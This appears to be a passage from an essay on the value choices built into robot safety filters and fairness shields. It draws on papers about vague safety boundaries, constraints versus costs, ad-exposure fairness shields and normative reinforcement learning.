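Möller, Hansson and Peterson (2006) argue in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* that safety depends on how uncertain the estimates are, as well as on the probability and severity of harm. Suppose two robots have the same estimated collision risk, but the first robot's estimate comes from 100 runs and the second's from 100,000. The second robot is safer in their sense. A designer can give the first robot a larger margin to make up for the weaker evidence, but how much larger is again a matter of judgement.

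Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in a longer paper also called *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't settle what counts as safe, because the word is vague in the same way as "heap". Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Similarly, no single centimetre separates a safe distance from a dangerous one.

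The paper describes three philosophical accounts of vagueness, each suggesting a different way to set the robot's half-metre limit. If a precise boundary exists but nobody has found it yet, designers should gather more information, for example by studying people's preferences. If human values are too varied for any single scale, people need to be able to refuse a design. If a word means whatever a community agrees it means, a factory and a nursing home can set different limits.

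Dobbe and colleagues consider each account incomplete. They borrow the term *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for a choice between options that differ in kind and matter about equally, without either being better. A care robot that keeps its distance protects a resident's privacy, while one that stays within reach can steady her if she stumbles. Even with better statistics about falls, she might not know which to prefer. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that the people affected need to deliberate about such choices, and that designers should treat dissent as useful feedback.

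This is a good explanation of why the half-metre limit is open to dispute, but some cases are clear even though the boundary is vague. For example, a robot driving at full speed into a toddler is unsafe on any of these accounts.

Even a precise definition of safety can mislead people if they expect too much of it. In *Appropriateness is all you need!*, Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023) criticise the assumption that a chatbot is acceptable to deploy once it is "safe", which they call *safety-normativity*. They also point out that a tool's safety always depends on the person, since a hammer suitable for an adult may be dangerous for a child. People could easily assume that a robot is likewise acceptable to deploy once it has a certified collision filter. Its maker might then dismiss a complaint about a blocked pavement by saying the robot is safe.

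### Duties and costs

Designers also make an ethical choice when they decide whether a norm should be a constraint or a cost. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues, 2017) compares the constraints in a car's controller to duties, which hold regardless of the consequences, and its costs to consequences, which the controller weighs against one another. On this reading, a robot with a safety filter applies duty-based ethics to collisions and consequence-based ethics to everything else. That combination is an ethical position, though one many people would find reasonable.

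Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested both ways of handling a rule. In their simulation, a robot arm pushed a cube across a nine-cell grid, and a rule prohibited the cube from entering the centre cell. One planner ignored the rule. Another penalised breaking it, so that doing so was worthwhile only if it brought the cube at least half a cell closer to its goal. A third discarded every plan that it predicted would break the rule. Each planner made 400 runs.

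| How the planner treated the rule | Cube reached its goal | Cube stayed out of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| As a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| As a constraint | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The constraint reduced both the robot's violations and its success rate. Part of the drop in success came from another rule, which made this robot stop after a violation. Some violations still occurred because the system often mispredicted where the cube would end up.

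The team also found that the rule had several reasonable readings. "The cube must not be in the centre cell" could refer to the middle of the cube or to any part of it, and could apply all the time or only when the cube is at rest. Depending on the reading, the same 400 runs with the constraint obeyed the rule between 65.5% and 97.8% of the time. An engineer could therefore report near-perfect compliance without changing the robot's behaviour. The rolling robot's half-metre limit is also ambiguous, because it could be measured from a person's torso, their outstretched hand or their guide dog. Waldner and colleagues want lawmakers to state the exact reading they intend for each rule, so that others can check the engineer's choice.

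### The same mechanism with different norms

Shields can also enforce norms unrelated to collisions, which makes it easier to distinguish the mechanism from the rule someone installs in it. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, consider a website that shows ads from two companies. If the companies bid the same amount, each should get half the ad slots, within ten percentage points. Suppose company A has had 40 of the first 100 slots and the website chooses company B again. A's share would fall to 40 out of 101, just under 40%, so a simple shield gives the slot to A instead.

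Suppose A bids three times as much as B and has had 70 of the first 100 places. If shares should follow the bids, A's target is 75%, and the shield does nothing. If both companies deserve equal exposure, the target is 50%, and the shield starts giving A's places to B. Only the target differs between the two programs, and choosing it means deciding what is fair.

Cano and colleagues propose a gentler version that intervenes at random, with a probability that rises as the shares move away from the target. With one possible setting, the shield would overturn 3% of the decisions in A's favour when A's share is 60% and the target is 50%, and 12% when A's share is 70%. Designers still have to choose how soon the fairness rule should start to apply and what probability of missing the target is acceptable, and Cano and colleagues say both choices depend on the application.

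Designers also have to decide whether a shield should let later decisions make up for earlier ones. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a system accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B in its first 1,000 decisions, a difference within the permitted limit. A *dynamic* shield counts those earlier decisions and would allow acceptance rates of 50% for A and 72% for B in the next period. A *static* shield applies the limit to each period separately and wouldn't allow such a large difference. People who think group B deserves compensation will prefer the dynamic shield, while members of group A who apply only in the later period may not.

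Other methods enforce legal or ethical norms while a robot learns. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) translates the robot's situation and the relevant norms into a logic of obligations and permissions. A theorem prover then checks whether the learner has broken a norm and should be penalized. Neufeld reports that the method works regardless of the size of the penalty, but someone still has to supply the norms. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) mentions respect for private spaces and cultural notions of decency as possible norms, but doesn't yet address conflicts between them. Families who disagree about decency could therefore give the same software opposite rules.

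The mechanism is therefore roughly neutral, because it works for whoever sets its rule, though it favours norms that are easy to express in terms of what the robot can measure. But a filter on a working robot always has a particular rule installed, and that rule isn't neutral just because the software is.

### Value-laden but not contested

Every filter is value-laden, because there would be no reason to build one unless some outcomes were bad. But critics go too far if they conclude that every filter favours some people's values over others'. Preventing fractures depends on a value judgement, but hardly anyone near the robot will dispute it. A filter might therefore be neutral if it enforced only what everyone affected agrees on.

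The rolling robot shows how far such agreement could go. Suppose everyone accepts the half-metre limit, but some want the filter to assume that people stand still and others want it to allow for sprinters. When the robot is moving at full speed, they all want it to brake if the gap is below 1.06 m, and none do if it is above 10.36 m. They disagree about gaps between those distances. If nobody wants to assume that people move slower than 1.6 m/s or faster than 4.6 m/s, the disagreement narrows to gaps between 2.26 m and 4.51 m.

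People agree about some cases, but the filter also has to handle distances where they disagree about whether the robot should brake. If it brakes only where everyone agrees that it should, it follows the least cautious view and overrides people who want more caution. If it brakes wherever anyone wants it to, it will be too slow for people who need it to be quick.

### Fair procedures and personal settings

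Designers could look for a neutral way of choosing limits, rather than for neutral limits. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give people channels for dissent. They also ask whether people can withdraw from a system (*exit*) or influence it (*voice*). A patient may be able to refuse a care robot, but a pedestrian can't easily avoid a delivery robot on the only pavement. In their earlier paper, Dobbe and colleagues mention Phoenix residents who complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in Waymo's tests of self-driving cars. Early consultation matters even more for the guardrails that Kim and colleagues propose, because those guardrails are designed to be impossible to bypass once the robot is running.

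An open procedure can make a limit more legitimate and may reveal problems that the engineers missed. It doesn't make the limit neutral, because the people who lose the argument are still subject to it. Dobbe and colleagues say that developers should keep open the option of not building a system if no consensus emerges, but that decision also disappoints someone, such as a patient who wanted the robot's help.

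Personal settings are closer to neutral when a choice affects only one person. Someone who lives alone can tell the robot how far away to stay, and the filter will enforce her choice instead of the designer's, within the range the designer allows. In a shared home, one resident's limits can keep the robot from reaching another, as Ana's rule about the rug did. Visitors still depend on a default that someone else chose.

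A more modest claim than neutrality is that a filter can be *impartial*, meaning that it applies the same published rules to everyone, whatever job the robot is doing. Impartial rules can still be bad, but people can read and dispute them because they are published. To apply them impartially, the robot would need sensors that detect children as reliably as adults.
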